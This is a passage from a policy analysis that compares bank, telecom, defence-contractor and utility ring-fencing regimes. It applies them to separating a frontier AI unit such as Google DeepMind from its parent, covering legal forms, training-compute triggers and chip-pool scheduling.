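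In August 2007 the FCC decided not to bring the expired duties back, even though it assumed for the purposes of the decision that AT&T, Qwest and Verizon could still use their local networks to raise rivals' costs (summarised in Federal Register, 2007). It found that duplicate officers, directors and employees were expensive, and that separation denied the companies savings available to integrated competitors. The companies were also selling local and long-distance service in ways that made the distinction less meaningful to customers. The FCC relied instead on cheaper rules, including the duties to serve rivals as quickly as themselves and to count the full price of network access. The UK regulator's 2026 proposal to drop the shared services rules rests on similar reasoning.

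For an AI unit, requiring separate officers and employees would probably make the most difference. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis in August 2026, is also still Google's chief AI architect, and a rule like section 272 would make him give up one of those posts. The requirement to make contracts public would be harder to apply to an AI unit, because a contract that described its chips, sites and security would help anyone trying to steal its models. A drafter could instead require that the contracts go to a regulator in confidence.

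Equal access for competitors would be a poor fit, because requiring the unit to offer every other company whatever it supplied to Search could spread a model that the government wanted to contain. An expiry date is also harder to justify than it was for telephones, because more competition might reduce the government's reliance on one developer but wouldn't make a dangerous model safer.

### Defence contractors with foreign owners

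A US company needs government clearance to work on classified contracts. A foreign owner might order the company to hand over secrets or neglect a contract, so US security rules let the owner keep its investment but restrict how it can use its control. Under section 117.11 of title 32 in the eCFR, a company is subject to foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. The foreign interest need not have used that power. The separability test similarly depends on whether the parent could withhold consent, even if it has never done so.

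The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) administers these arrangements for the Pentagon. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes several, which become stricter as the owner's power increases. A British citizen's 10% voting stake, with no right to a board seat, might require only a board resolution in which the directors certify that the shareholder will not get access to classified information. A Danish company's 25% stake, with a right to a board seat, might require a security control agreement, with at least one outside director. Effective control requires a special security agreement, a proxy agreement or a voting trust.

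Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps its voting rights and a direct voice in the business but can't have a majority on the board. DCSA describes a board with three outside directors, one or two company officers with clearances, and one or two inside directors who represent the owner. On the smallest board, the owner's representative has one vote in five. The outside directors must be US citizens living in the United States, hold clearances, and have had no previous involvement with the company or its owner. The company can't see top secret and certain other sensitive information unless the government determines that access is consistent with national security.

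Under a proxy agreement, three cleared US citizens, whom the government must approve, vote the owner's shares and sit on the board, and only they can elect its other members. The owner remains the beneficiary of the shares but can veto only the sale of a substantial part of the company, a mortgage of its assets or shares, a merger or reorganisation, dissolution, and a bankruptcy filing. A voting trust is almost the same, but the owner also transfers legal title to the shares to the trustees. Both arrangements, unlike a special security agreement, require the company to have the organisation and finances to run as a viable business without its owner. The company can then compete for any classified contract.

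All of these arrangements except the board resolution require a permanent board committee, the government security committee, to oversee the safeguards. The company's security officer is its principal adviser, and management can't appoint or replace that officer without the agreement of the committee's chair. The regulation also provides for four more detailed plans:

- A technology control plan uses badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep non-US citizens from information they have no authority to see.
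- An electronic communications plan maps the networks that the company shares with its owner and those that the owner can't enter. It covers firewalls, remote administration, maintenance and separate email servers.
- An affiliated operations plan covers services that the company and its owner's group provide to each other, including any that pass through an outside supplier.
- A facilities location plan deals with offices near the owner's. The company generally can't work at the same address.

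The communications plan also covers telephone and video calls. It is meant to prevent interference as well as leaks, because a parent can interfere with a contract by sending instructions. According to DCSA, the plan must prevent affiliates from using their influence to harm classified work, and the company must submit it within 45 days of signing the main agreement. *Electronic Communications*, an archived guidance page from DCSA's predecessor, DSS, describes government inspectors checking whether communications with the parent complied with the agreement. Under a special security agreement, the security committee decides how much notice the owner must give of routine business visits, while under a proxy agreement no visit by the owner counts as routine.

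DCSA meets the committee at least once a year, and the chair must report every breach, including accidental ones. The agreements expire after five years. Inspectors can therefore see how an arrangement works in practice and change it before renewal.

The contractor and its owner can still share services if the government approves. The UK's rule 9.1 lists the types of group company that may supply a ring-fenced bank, whereas the US government assesses each shared service. The American approach could distinguish payroll software from the system that controls access to model weights, but it would take more of the regulator's time because every new service would need an assessment.

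These agreements are closer to the AI case than bank lending caps are, because a parent can damage an AI unit without moving any money. It could copy the weights over an internal network, reassign the unit's chips or move its researchers to another project. An electronic communications plan would at least make the unit list which of the parent's administrators can log in to the machines holding its weights. A board of proxy holders could refuse an instruction to release the chips, although its refusal would achieve little if the parent still owned and operated the data centre. If a government later took control, the unit would also already have a board and managers used to working without the owner's instructions.

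Under a proxy agreement, the government approves the proxy holders but doesn't direct the business through them, so the agreement is not itself a takeover. The main sanction for rejecting the arrangements is losing eligibility for classified work, which puts little pressure on a reluctant parent if the company doesn't want such work. The regime also covers foreign owners, while Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are American. A legislature would have to apply the same controls to a domestic parent, define model weights as protected information, and create penalties for refusing. It would also have to add a duty to continue essential services, because the regulation doesn't oblige a foreign parent to keep supplying its subsidiary.

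A May 2024 Pentagon instruction extends reviews of foreign ownership to unclassified contracts, according to *New DOD Rules on Contractor Reporting and Mitigating Foreign Ownership*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The department could cancel a sensitive contract or make the company change its structure. In July 2026, CODSIA (2026), a council of defence industry associations, commented on the procurement rule that would put the instruction into practice. It argued that the rule should not become a preference for domestic companies and asked the department to avoid excessive reporting when ownership changes during a contract. Even if the department adopts the rule, it could act only where there is a foreign interest.

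### Oncor and the bankruptcy of its parent

Oncor runs electricity transmission and distribution lines in Texas. According to a customer notice from Oncor (2007), Oncor and Texas Energy Future Holdings, the partnership buying its parent, filed an application with the state's utility regulator in April 2007. After the buyout, investment funds affiliated with KKR, TPG and Goldman Sachs controlled the group. Its holding company, Energy Future Holdings, also owned power stations and an electricity retailer, and had billions of dollars of debt from the deal.

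Oncor Holdings' *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2014 describe the ring-fence around both Oncor and its immediate parent, Oncor Holdings. In November 2008 Oncor sold a 19.75% stake to outside investors, who would have their own reasons to object if Energy Future tried to take value out of Oncor. Independent directors held a majority on both boards. The ring-fenced companies kept separate books and managed their own cash. They could not give credit support to the rest of the group or receive it, and neither side was liable for the other's debts.

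These measures also addressed a bankruptcy risk. A US court can sometimes combine the assets and debts of related companies, which lawyers call substantive consolidation. If the court had done this, Energy Future's creditors could have made claims on Oncor's electricity network. Separate books, independent directors and separate debts gave the court less reason to combine the companies.

Energy Future's difficulties still affected Oncor before the bankruptcy. The Dallas Observer's *Will the Firewall Protecting Oncor From Its Basketcase Parent Company Keep It* reported that Oncor still had an investment-grade credit rating but that the ratings agency Moody's had changed its outlook to negative. Energy Future relied on Oncor's dividends and was using its stake in the company to support further borrowing. Moody's thought the ring-fence was "beginning to show signs of pressure". Even when a ban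 on credit support stops a subsidiary from guaranteeing its parent's loans, the parent can still borrow against its shares in the subsidiary.

Energy Future and most of its subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy on 29 April 2014, but Oncor and Oncor Holdings stayed out of the proceedings. At that point, the rest of the group owed Oncor about $129 million, mostly for delivering electricity, and bankruptcy law prevented Oncor from suing to recover it. The court then allowed Energy Future to pay certain earlier debts to keep its operations stable, and by March 2015 Oncor had collected $127 million.

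The accounts show few signs of disruption. Oncor Holdings, whose results are almost entirely Oncor's, earned net income of $422 million in 2013 and $439 million in 2014. It invested about $1.1 billion in each year. It also distributed $202 million to its bankrupt parent in 2014, so the ring-fence still allowed the owner to receive profits.

Oncor still had financial ties to the rest of the group. A bankrupt sister company and its subsidiaries provided 25% of Oncor's revenue. Under a tax-sharing agreement, Energy Future owed Oncor Holdings $144 million at the end of 2014, up from $16 million a year earlier. A Texas appeals court had also ruled that the regulator should take account of the tax the group saved by using losses elsewhere to offset Oncor's profits. Oncor estimated that the ruling could cost it up to $130 million and sought a further appeal. Pensions and health benefits also linked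 the companies. From July 2014, Oncor sponsored a retiree health plan that included some of Energy Future's former employees.

In January 2015 the bankruptcy court approved a process for selling Energy Future's interest in Oncor. Oncor's *EFH Bankruptcy Proceedings*, from its 2017 accounts, confirms that the ring-fenced companies had still not joined the case. Sempra, a California energy group, completed the purchase on 9 March 2018, according to its *Form 8-K/A*. It acquired the companies above Oncor and, through them, about 80% of Oncor. Oncor's power lines, contracts and employees were already in a separate company, so Sempra didn't have to separate them from a larger business.

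It is hard to know how much the ring-fence contributed to this outcome. The 2014 accounts record only management's belief that the measures reduced Oncor's exposure. Oncor also had regulated income and physical assets worth about $12.5 billion, whereas DeepMind Technologies has almost no physical assets. Energy Future's creditors wanted Oncor to keep its value because they hoped to benefit from the sale. An AI unit's parent might instead be solvent, oppose the takeover and have no reason to help the unit succeed under its new controller. Oncor is therefore good evidence that a ring-fence can protect a subsidiary when its parent runs out of money, but weaker evidence that it would work against a parent that wants to obstruct a separation.

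### The five regimes compared

The US models mainly protect the subsidiary, its customers or its secrets. Oncor's measures also shielded the rest of the group from Oncor's debts, but none of the four models requires the parent to show that its other businesses could operate without the subsidiary. The UK's operational continuity rules come closest to this, because they apply to investment banks as well as ring-fenced banks. The table shows section 272 as it stood before its main duties expired.

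| Regime | Money | Governance | Staff | Information | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ring-fenced banks | Arm's-length dealings, limits on financial exposures, own loss-absorbing resources | Separate company under common ownership | Regular secondments only from inside the ring-fence or a service company | Not a main target | Group supply only from inside the ring-fence or a service company, though the regulator proposes to end this; critical contracts must survive group distress |
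| Sections 23A and 23B | Caps of 10% and 20%, collateral, market terms | No separate board required | No separate staff required | No barrier required | No cap on volume, but market terms apply |
| Section 272 | Arm's-length dealings; no borrowing against the telephone company's assets | Separate officers and directors | Separate employees | Separate books, public contracts, equal access to network information | Network access on the same terms as rivals; no joint ownership of key facilities |
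| Foreign-ownership agreements | Financial independence under a proxy agreement or voting trust, but not a special security agreement | Owner has a minority of board seats, or proxy holders or trustees vote its shares | Cleared US citizens in sensitive posts | Controls on technology, networks, communications and visits | Allowed under a government-approved plan; generally separate premises |
| Oncor | Separate cash and debts; no credit support in either direction | Majority of independent directors; outside minority shareholder | Own employees, with some links through retirement benefits | Separate books and records | Electricity delivery to sister companies continued; tax-sharing agreement remained |

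## Drawing the boundary and choosing the legal form

Oncor was already a separate company when Sempra bought control of it. For an AI unit, a legislature would have to decide what goes into the separate company, which corporate groups must create one, and who should control its board. Company law and DeepMind's failed attempt to leave Google offer some guidance, but no state is known to have tried the boundary, triggers and anti-avoidance rules proposed below.

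### What goes inside

Work on a frontier model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from large amounts of text, code and images using thousands of chips. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Evaluators measure what it can do, including anything dangerous, and safety researchers look for ways to control it. Other engineers serve the model, running it on data-centre chips to answer customers' requests. Some conglomerates also design the chips.

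A narrow boundary would cover only the research teams and the newest model weights. A wide one would cover everything needed to run a frontier model, including the data centres, chip designers and serving systems. Suppose a group has 100,000 AI chips and uses 50,000 for training, 10,000 to serve outside developers and 40,000 to answer queries in its own search engine, email and other products. The unit would hold none of these chips under the narrow boundary and all of them under the wide one.

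Each boundary fails a different half of the separability test. With the narrow boundary, a state that took over the unit would have its researchers and weights but no hardware to run the models on unless the parent agreed to help. The parent's other businesses could carry on for a while with the models they already had. With the wide boundary, the unit could train and serve models by itself, but the search engine would lose the chips it uses to answer queries.

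An intermediate boundary could pass both halves of the test if contracts covered the gaps. The unit would get the 50,000 training chips and the 10,000 that serve outside developers, and the parent would keep the other 40,000. As a rule of thumb, an activity belongs inside the boundary if the unit would stop without it and couldn't quickly buy it elsewhere. If the parent's other businesses would stop without it too, it could go into a service company, as a UK bank's shared data centre can, or stay with the parent under a contract that a regulator can enforce.

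By this rule, pretraining and most later training belong inside the fence. The parent's product teams would still want to adapt models for search or email, and a licence could let them do limited further training. Safety researchers and evaluators also belong inside, because they work with the weights every day and would otherwise need constant access across the fence. A government that took over the unit because of a dangerous model would also need these staff immediately. But a regulator shouldn't rely on the unit's own evaluators to decide whether the rules apply to the unit.

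Chip design is harder to place. A unit without chip designers could keep running on the chips it already had, while the parent's cloud business would still need new designs. That favours leaving the designers with the parent and giving the unit an enforceable right to buy the chips. Amazon would then have to split up the organisation that combines its model builders and chip designers. If a takeover lasted longer than a generation of chips, the unit would depend on the supply contract to keep up with competitors.

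The unit would have to serve the model to outside developers and government customers, while the parent would have to run a licensed copy for its own products. This duplication would cost money. The law would also need to include a power to withdraw the parent's copy in case the government wanted to contain the model. The parent would have to show in advance that its products could switch to an older model or another supplier. The Gemini app could stay with the parent, but its team would need a new manager outside Google DeepMind.

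### Which groups must comply

A ring-fence needs a trigger, the condition that brings a group under the rules. Training compute is the easiest to measure. The EU's AI Act already uses it for a different purpose. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so attracts extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. For many models, a common estimate is:

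training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text or other data that the model learns from. For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU threshold.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, while the largest training runs keep growing. A fixed threshold would therefore miss some capable models and catch a growing number that are no longer near the frontier. The UK raised its deposit threshold for banks six years after ring-fencing took full effect, but an AI threshold would need revision far more often.

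A capability trigger would apply when a model passed a set test, such as completing a cyberattack without human help. This is closer to what a government cares about. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, and a group would then need years to separate the unit that built it. Developers would have a reason to choose easy tests or to prepare their models badly for hard ones, and borderline results could end up in court.

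Under the third option, designation, a minister or regulator lists the groups that must comply. This suits an industry with a handful of leading developers, and each group would know whether it had to comply. It also encourages lobbying, so the law should require published reasons and allow an appeal. The order should name the group and the activities covered, not just one company. If a British order in 2022 had named only DeepMind Technologies Limited, it would have left out Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023.

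The three triggers work best in combination. A group that planned a training run above the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator. The regulator would then decide whether to designate the group, based on the capability of its models and how much its other businesses would suffer in a takeover. The EU Act doesn't rely on compute alone either, because the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. A developer with no other large business, such as Anthropic, could stay outside the regime. Designation should last for a fixed period, so that a group couldn't escape by postponing one training run.

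### Keeping frontier work inside the fence

Google ran DeepMind and Google Brain as separate laboratories from 2014 to 2023, so one group can support two strong AI teams. If a ring-fence covered only one team, the parent could build its next model in the other. UK banking law deals with the same problem by regulating an activity, deposit-taking, wherever in the group it happens. An AI law could similarly allow only the ring-fenced unit to train general-purpose models above a set level of compute. Specialised models for advertising or weather forecasting would stay outside the ring-fence.

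The regulator would have to count related training runs together. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, and a product team takes a licensed model that needed 8 × 10^25 and trains it for another 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the limit even though neither run was. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, is harder to police because it can transfer much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. If the regulator counted all the larger model's compute, it would also catch harmless small models, so a capability test would probably work better for distilled models.

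A parent could also pay for frontier work at a company it doesn't own. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, August 2026) reported that chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues were leaving to start a company in which Google would invest. Nothing suggests that they were trying to avoid regulation, but a ring-fenced group could use the same arrangement to do so. The control test in the US bank rules would apply to a parent with a 25% voting stake or a controlling influence. For AI, the definition of influence should also cover a parent that supplies most of a start-up's chips or has exclusive rights to its models.

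Assets can also leave the unit before the rules take effect. DeepMind's 2019 accounts record that it distributed intellectual property to another group company on 31 October that year, as part of a wider reorganisation. The property had a book value of nil, so the transfer left little trace on the balance sheet. It may have related only to Streams, an app for hospital clinicians, because DeepMind's 2018 accounts mention a plan to transfer that app's intellectual property. UK insolvency law lets courts reverse some transfers that a company made for too little money in the two years before it failed, and an AI law could include a similar look-back period.

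After a state takeover, a ban on training models outside the unit would stop the parent from building a new model that its search engine may need. The government would have no reason to keep the ban if it took the unit to secure a military supplier, but if it acted because the model was dangerous, lifting the ban would let the parent start building the same thing again. The law could let the ban lapse at takeover unless the government renewed it and gave reasons. If the ban were renewed, the parent would have to buy a model from another developer.

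### Five legal forms

The table compares five legal forms the unit could take. It assumes company law like that of the UK or Delaware, where Alphabet and many other large companies are incorporated. The ring-fencing law would have to add the approval of directors proposed in the third row.

| Form | Who appoints the directors | To whom they owe duties | What a state could transfer in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
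| Internal division | It has none; the parent chooses its managers | Managers answer to the parent | Nothing, until someone lists the assets, contracts and staff |
| Wholly owned subsidiary | The parent | The subsidiary, though its only shareholder's interests largely decide what that means | All the shares |
| Subsidiary with a majority of independent directors | The parent, with a regulator's approval | The subsidiary, plus any duty that the ring-fencing law adds | All the shares, with a working board |
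| Partly owned company | Mainly the parent, though outside investors may have seats | The company, with legal protection for minority shareholders | The parent's stake, which gives control if it carries most of the votes |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless its charter gives others a say | The corporation, while balancing profit, the people it affects and a stated public benefit | All the shares, if one owner holds them |

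An internal division gives the parent the most freedom. One anonymous engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis before it replaced him as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026. A company can normally make such changes without a shareholder vote or a regulator's permission. A government could order a parent to keep a division's budget and managers separate, but it could not take shares in the division, because a division has none.

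A wholly owned subsidiary's shares are easy to transfer, but its board offers little resistance to the parent. Delaware's highest court held in 1988 that the directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary should manage it in the interests of the parent. UK directors owe their duties to the company and must promote its success for the benefit of its shareholders, in this case the parent. If they refuse an instruction, the parent can normally replace them by a simple majority vote.

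Independent directors can be removed in the same way, so an independent majority offers little protection unless the law also requires a regulator's consent to dismiss them. The law should also oblige them to keep the unit able to run without the parent. Otherwise, they could properly agree to a cheaper arrangement that made it more dependent. With those protections, the board could refuse to hand back chips or staff before a takeover and stay in office afterwards.

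Outside shareholders have their own money at stake, so they may notice when a parent takes value out of the company, as Oncor's minority investors had reason to. They also complicate a state takeover. A state that bought an 80% stake would control the board, but it might still need to protect the holders of the other 20% from decisions that served public policy but hurt the company. It could buy them out too, at a higher total price.

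Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must consider the people affected by its conduct as well as its shareholders, which might help them justify delaying a profitable but risky model. But enforcement is weak inside a corporate group, because only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over a failure to balance these interests. A parent that owned all the shares would be the only one able to sue, and it could also vote to abandon the status. The UK has a rough equivalent, the community interest company, whose regulator can appoint a manager in cases of misconduct or to protect the company's property. That power resembles a takeover, although Parliament designed it for social enterprises.

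A wholly owned subsidiary whose board has a protected majority of independent directors looks the most practical form for a state that wants the option of taking control quickly. The parent keeps the profits, and a transfer of shares doesn't involve other investors. A public benefit purpose could be added later if the state wanted one. Since a large AI unit will have companies in several countries, they should all sit under one holding company whose shares the state could take. Each country's courts would still have to accept the change of control.

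### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried for years to get a separate legal form for the company. They had left its board when Google bought it. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show that Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman resigned as directors on 24 January 2014 and that three new directors were appointed the same day. One of them, Kenneth Yi, was still a director more than a decade later.

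The Wall Street Journal reported on the negotiations in May 2021, citing people familiar with them. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), DeepMind's founders had considered, among other ideas, a legal structure used by non-profit groups. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

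They reportedly called the new body a "global interest company" and proposed a board of nine, with three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. UK law has no such type of company, so lawyers would have had to adapt an existing one. One candidate is a company limited by guarantee, a form many charities use, which has members instead of shareholders. The members usually elect the board, so a state that wanted control would have to replace the members or change the company's constitution rather than buy shares.

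A majority on a nine-member board is five votes, so Alphabet's three members would have needed two of the three independents to outvote DeepMind's three, and vice versa. The independents could have decided any dispute between the two companies, but they couldn't have stopped something both wanted. Much would therefore have depended on who chose the independents and whether Alphabet could remove them.

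Such a board would also have obstructed a government. A state that took over Alphabet's seats would have had three of nine votes and still needed two independents to direct the company. The founders wanted to prevent any one body from controlling their technology, whereas the ring-fence considered here is meant to let a state take control when the law allows it. A drafter adapting DeepMind's proposal would have to add a power to suspend or replace the board, with rules on when a government could use it.

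The founders also looked for money elsewhere. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis says that he and Suleyman got LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-out, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* gives this summary from an interview with Mallaby.

Hoffman's $1 billion pledge would have covered roughly one year of DeepMind's expenses. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* put the UK company's administrative expenses for 2019 at £717 million, against turnover of £265.5 million. The pledge was worth about £730 million at the exchange rate in Thomson (2020), *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, which reported that Google waived a £1.1 billion loan to the company in the same year. An independent DeepMind would have needed a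 long-term contract with Google or a series of new investors, and it would probably have had to keep buying Google's compute.

Google called off the talks in 2021. According to the Journal's sources, Hassabis told staff on a video call in April that negotiations for more autonomy had ended, and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Google had no legal duty to agree to anything else. It owned the company and was paying for its losses, so the founders had little to bargain with beyond their willingness to stay.

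In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. If DeepMind had become independent before then, Google would still have had Brain's researchers to build models for Search and its other products, and a later takeover of DeepMind would have hurt Google less. The merger made the second half of the separability test harder to pass, though it may also have helped the business. Mallaby told Axios that Google and Hassabis had "counterpunched so effectively" against OpenAI. Axios suggested that the arrangement Hassabis couldn't escape might now be his greatest advantage, because Google's cash means he doesn't have to raise money. A ring-fence would have to preserve or replace that funding.

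### One share, two directors and no employees

DeepMind Technologies Limited remained a separate company, and its 2024 accounts show that it has issued only one share, with a nominal value of £0.0001. Companies House records show that DeepMind Holdings Limited, another UK company, replaced Alphabet in November 2019 as the holder of at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. Legally, transferring the single share would be enough to change control of DeepMind Technologies.

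The company had two directors in 2024, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of whom runs Google DeepMind. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* states that managers have authority over daily operations and give Alphabet's board and the company's own directors relevant information about business relationships, research collaborations and compliance. The directors may be doing all that the law requires, but this arrangement would not prepare them to run an AI laboratory without Alphabet.

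The group controls both the company's revenue and its costs. It provides all the turnover, and in 2024 it charged the company £1,012 million for staff and related costs, about 91% of administrative expenses. The company made a profit of £174 million after tax that year, but in 2019 it had lost £477 million, Thomson reported. A buyer or a government couldn't tell from either figure whether the laboratory would cover its costs outside the group. The auditor also identified a risk that managers might override controls over the payroll and administrative costs that other group companies charge the company, and tested those charges.

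OpenAI's UK subsidiary has a similar source of income but more substance. According to *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, the American parent refunds the British company's costs and adds a margin. The British company had turnover of £293 million in 2025 and a profit after tax of £20.3 million, while OpenAI as a whole made large losses. It had an average of 110 employees, up from 55 a year earlier. A state that took over the company would therefore get researchers and engineers along with the shares, provided they stayed, but the company's only large customer would still be the parent.

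A state that took over DeepMind Technologies would mainly get claims for money. At the end of 2024, group companies owed it £459 million, including cash it had placed in a pool that the group manages. It owed them £118 million, repayable on demand. If the group deducted that debt and paid the remaining £341 million, the company could cover about four months of staff charges at the 2024 rate. Its other large assets were tax repayments of £212 million, which a British government that took over the company would be paying to a company it owned.

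Google would lose little. It could stop buying research from DeepMind Technologies Limited and have the same people do the work under a contract with another subsidiary, because the group already employs them elsewhere. The parent's businesses could run without the company only because most of what matters to them is outside it.

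## Separating the compute and the software that runs it

DeepMind Technologies Limited has almost no equipment, so a state that took its single share would still need Google's machines to train or run a model. Moving chips into the company would only partly solve this, because chips also need storage, networks, electricity and software, and a parent that controlled any one of these could stop them from working.

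### What the unit and its parent share

Large technology companies rarely reserve a chip permanently for one team. They pool their machines, and a program called a scheduler decides which job runs where. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma et al., 2015) describes the scheduler Google used at the time. An engineer submits a job with a priority and an estimate of the processors and memory it needs. Borg finds machines with enough room, starts the job, and restarts it elsewhere if a machine fails. It stops lower-priority jobs when a higher-priority one needs the space. The median pool had about 10,000 machines, and customer-facing services shared them with work that could wait.

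Whoever sets the priorities in such a system can stop a training run without touching a chip. A contract promising the AI unit "access" to the pool would therefore protect it poorly, because the parent could honour the contract and still put the unit's jobs at the back of the queue. Suddenly losing the scheduler would do less immediate harm. Verma and colleagues explained that jobs already running on Borg continue if its central controller fails, because each machine runs its own local agent. A unit cut off from the controller might keep answering customers for a while but couldn't start new jobs or replace those that failed.

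Training a large model is harder to schedule than ordinary work because thousands of chips must start together and constantly exchange results. *TPU v4* (Jouppi et al., 2023) describes a Google supercomputer with 4,096 of the company's own AI chips (TPUs), arranged in blocks of 64. Optical switches can join free blocks anywhere in the machine, so a job needn't wait for neighbouring blocks to become free. Google trained the largest of the first Gemini models across several data centres over its own network. If a ring-fence had given the AI unit just one of those sites, the unit would have needed more time or a smaller model.

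The unit also depends on shared systems that cost far less than chips:

- Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a fault.
- Identity systems check which engineers and programs may connect to a machine. They issue digital certificates that expire, sometimes within days, so a parent that stopped renewing them could disable the unit's software even on chips that the unit owned.
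- Electricity contracts and grid connections usually belong to the company that owns the site. A supplier that relied on the parent's credit may have a right to refuse a transfer, and a new grid connection can take years.

A regulator could require the unit to have its own identity system before any chips were moved. Electricity would take longer to arrange, so the law might have to let the supply contracts pass to the unit without the supplier's consent.

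An AI unit that uses its parent's in-house chips also depends on the parent for repairs and low-level software. A developer that uses Nvidia's chips gets these from an outside firm, whereas Google's AI unit gets much of this help from colleagues. If the chip designers stayed with the parent, as the previous section suggested, the unit's supply contract with the parent would have to cover spare parts, fault reports and software updates as well as new chips, whichever company owned the code.

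### Why groups pool their chips

Pooling saves money because different users are busy at different times. Verma and colleagues estimated that the median pool at Google would have needed 20% to 30% more machines if customer-facing services and lower-priority work had run on separate ones. Customer-facing services reserve capacity for rare surges and leave it idle the rest of the time. Borg, the software that assigns work to Google's machines, ran lower-priority work in that idle capacity, which handled about a fifth of the median pool's workload.

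Those pools were mostly ordinary servers, so the estimate is only a rough guide to AI chips. *MAST* (Choudhury et al., 2024) provides more direct evidence from Meta, where teams used to choose which region to train a model in. In the busiest region, high-priority work needed 2.63 times as many AI chips as were available. Meta then let a single scheduler place jobs and their data across all its regions, and the ratio fell to 0.98. A ring-fence that assigned whole regions to the unit could bring back some of this mismatch.

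Pooling keeps more chips assigned to jobs, but it doesn't ensure that each job uses them well. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon et al., 2019) studied a Microsoft cluster in which each team had a quota and could borrow other teams' idle chips. Chips assigned to a job were busy only about 52% of the time, in part because jobs spread over several servers lost time exchanging data. A regulator that asks for "utilisation" should specify whether it means the share of chips assigned to jobs or how busy those chips are. Otherwise, a parent whose chips were nearly all assigned could claim to have no spare capacity, even if those chips were idle almost half the time.

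### The extra capacity that separate sites need

Suppose a group has a pool of 100,000 AI chips. The AI unit uses 40,000 on average and 70,000 at its peak, when it trains a new model. The parent's other businesses use 50,000 on average and 60,000 at their peak. The pool can't meet both peaks at once. When the unit needs 70,000 chips, the other businesses postpone work that can wait and run on the remaining 30,000.

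On separate sites, neither could borrow from the other, and each would need enough chips for its own peak:

70,000 + 60,000 = 130,000 chips

The group would have to buy 30,000 more chips, an increase of 30%, to do the same work. Average use would still be 90,000 chips, so the share in use would fall from 90% to 69%. On the unit's own sites it would be 57%. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the building and network, the extra capacity would cost $1.2 billion.

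The group could buy fewer chips if the unit accepted slower training. If the peak comes from one training run that occupies 70,000 chips for 30 days, the same run on 55,000 chips would take about 38 days, assuming it slowed in proportion. The group would then need 115,000 chips, an increase of only 15%. The regulator should also ask why the peak was 70,000. Researchers tend to use whatever compute they can get, so the unit's past use of a shared pool may reflect how many chips were free more than how many it needed.

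### Four ways to supply the unit

The table compares four arrangements, all of them design options. "Capacity lost" refers to the illustrative group above.

| Arrangement | Who has administrator access | Who can switch it off | Day of takeover | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit owns dedicated sites | The unit's engineers | The unit, or its power and network suppliers | The machines keep running under the new controller | The group needs up to 30,000 extra chips |
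| The unit leases reserved capacity from the parent | The parent's engineers for the hardware, the unit's for its own jobs | The parent, though it would breach the lease | Supply continues if the lease survives the takeover and the parent obeys it | Little if the parent can borrow idle chips; otherwise as for dedicated sites |
| A service company owns the fleet and supplies both | The service company's engineers | The service company's managers | Both customers keep their supply, provided neither can give the managers orders | Little while both customers share the pool |
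| An outside cloud supplies the unit | The cloud company's engineers for the hardware, the unit's for its own systems | The cloud company | Supply continues if the contract survives the takeover | The unit must reserve enough for its peak or risk going short; the parent may have chips to spare |

Dedicated sites give the unit the most independence. A group with many data centres could assign existing buildings to the unit rather than build new ones, although either the unit or Search would first have to move out of any building they share. The unit would also need its own operators and spare parts, or it would soon depend on the parent's engineers.

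A lease costs less but depends on the parent complying with it. The parent can cut off access in minutes, and a court order to restore it might take days. The lease should therefore list the specific machines, forbid the parent to interrupt the unit's jobs, and continue after a change of control. The parent's engineers should need the unit's permission each time they log in. On the day of a takeover, the unit should be able to block all their remote access, which is safe only if its own staff have practised running the machines.

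UK bank regulation contains some useful clauses for such a lease. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects contracts for critical services to let a company keep using them for a reasonable period after its group sells it. The customer must be able to know or calculate the charges in advance. If a bank can't show that it would keep access to another group company's technology, premises or other operational assets in a resolution, the regulator may expect the bank to own or lease those assets itself. An AI regulator could likewise accept a contract at first and require a transfer of chips if tests showed that the contract wouldn't work.

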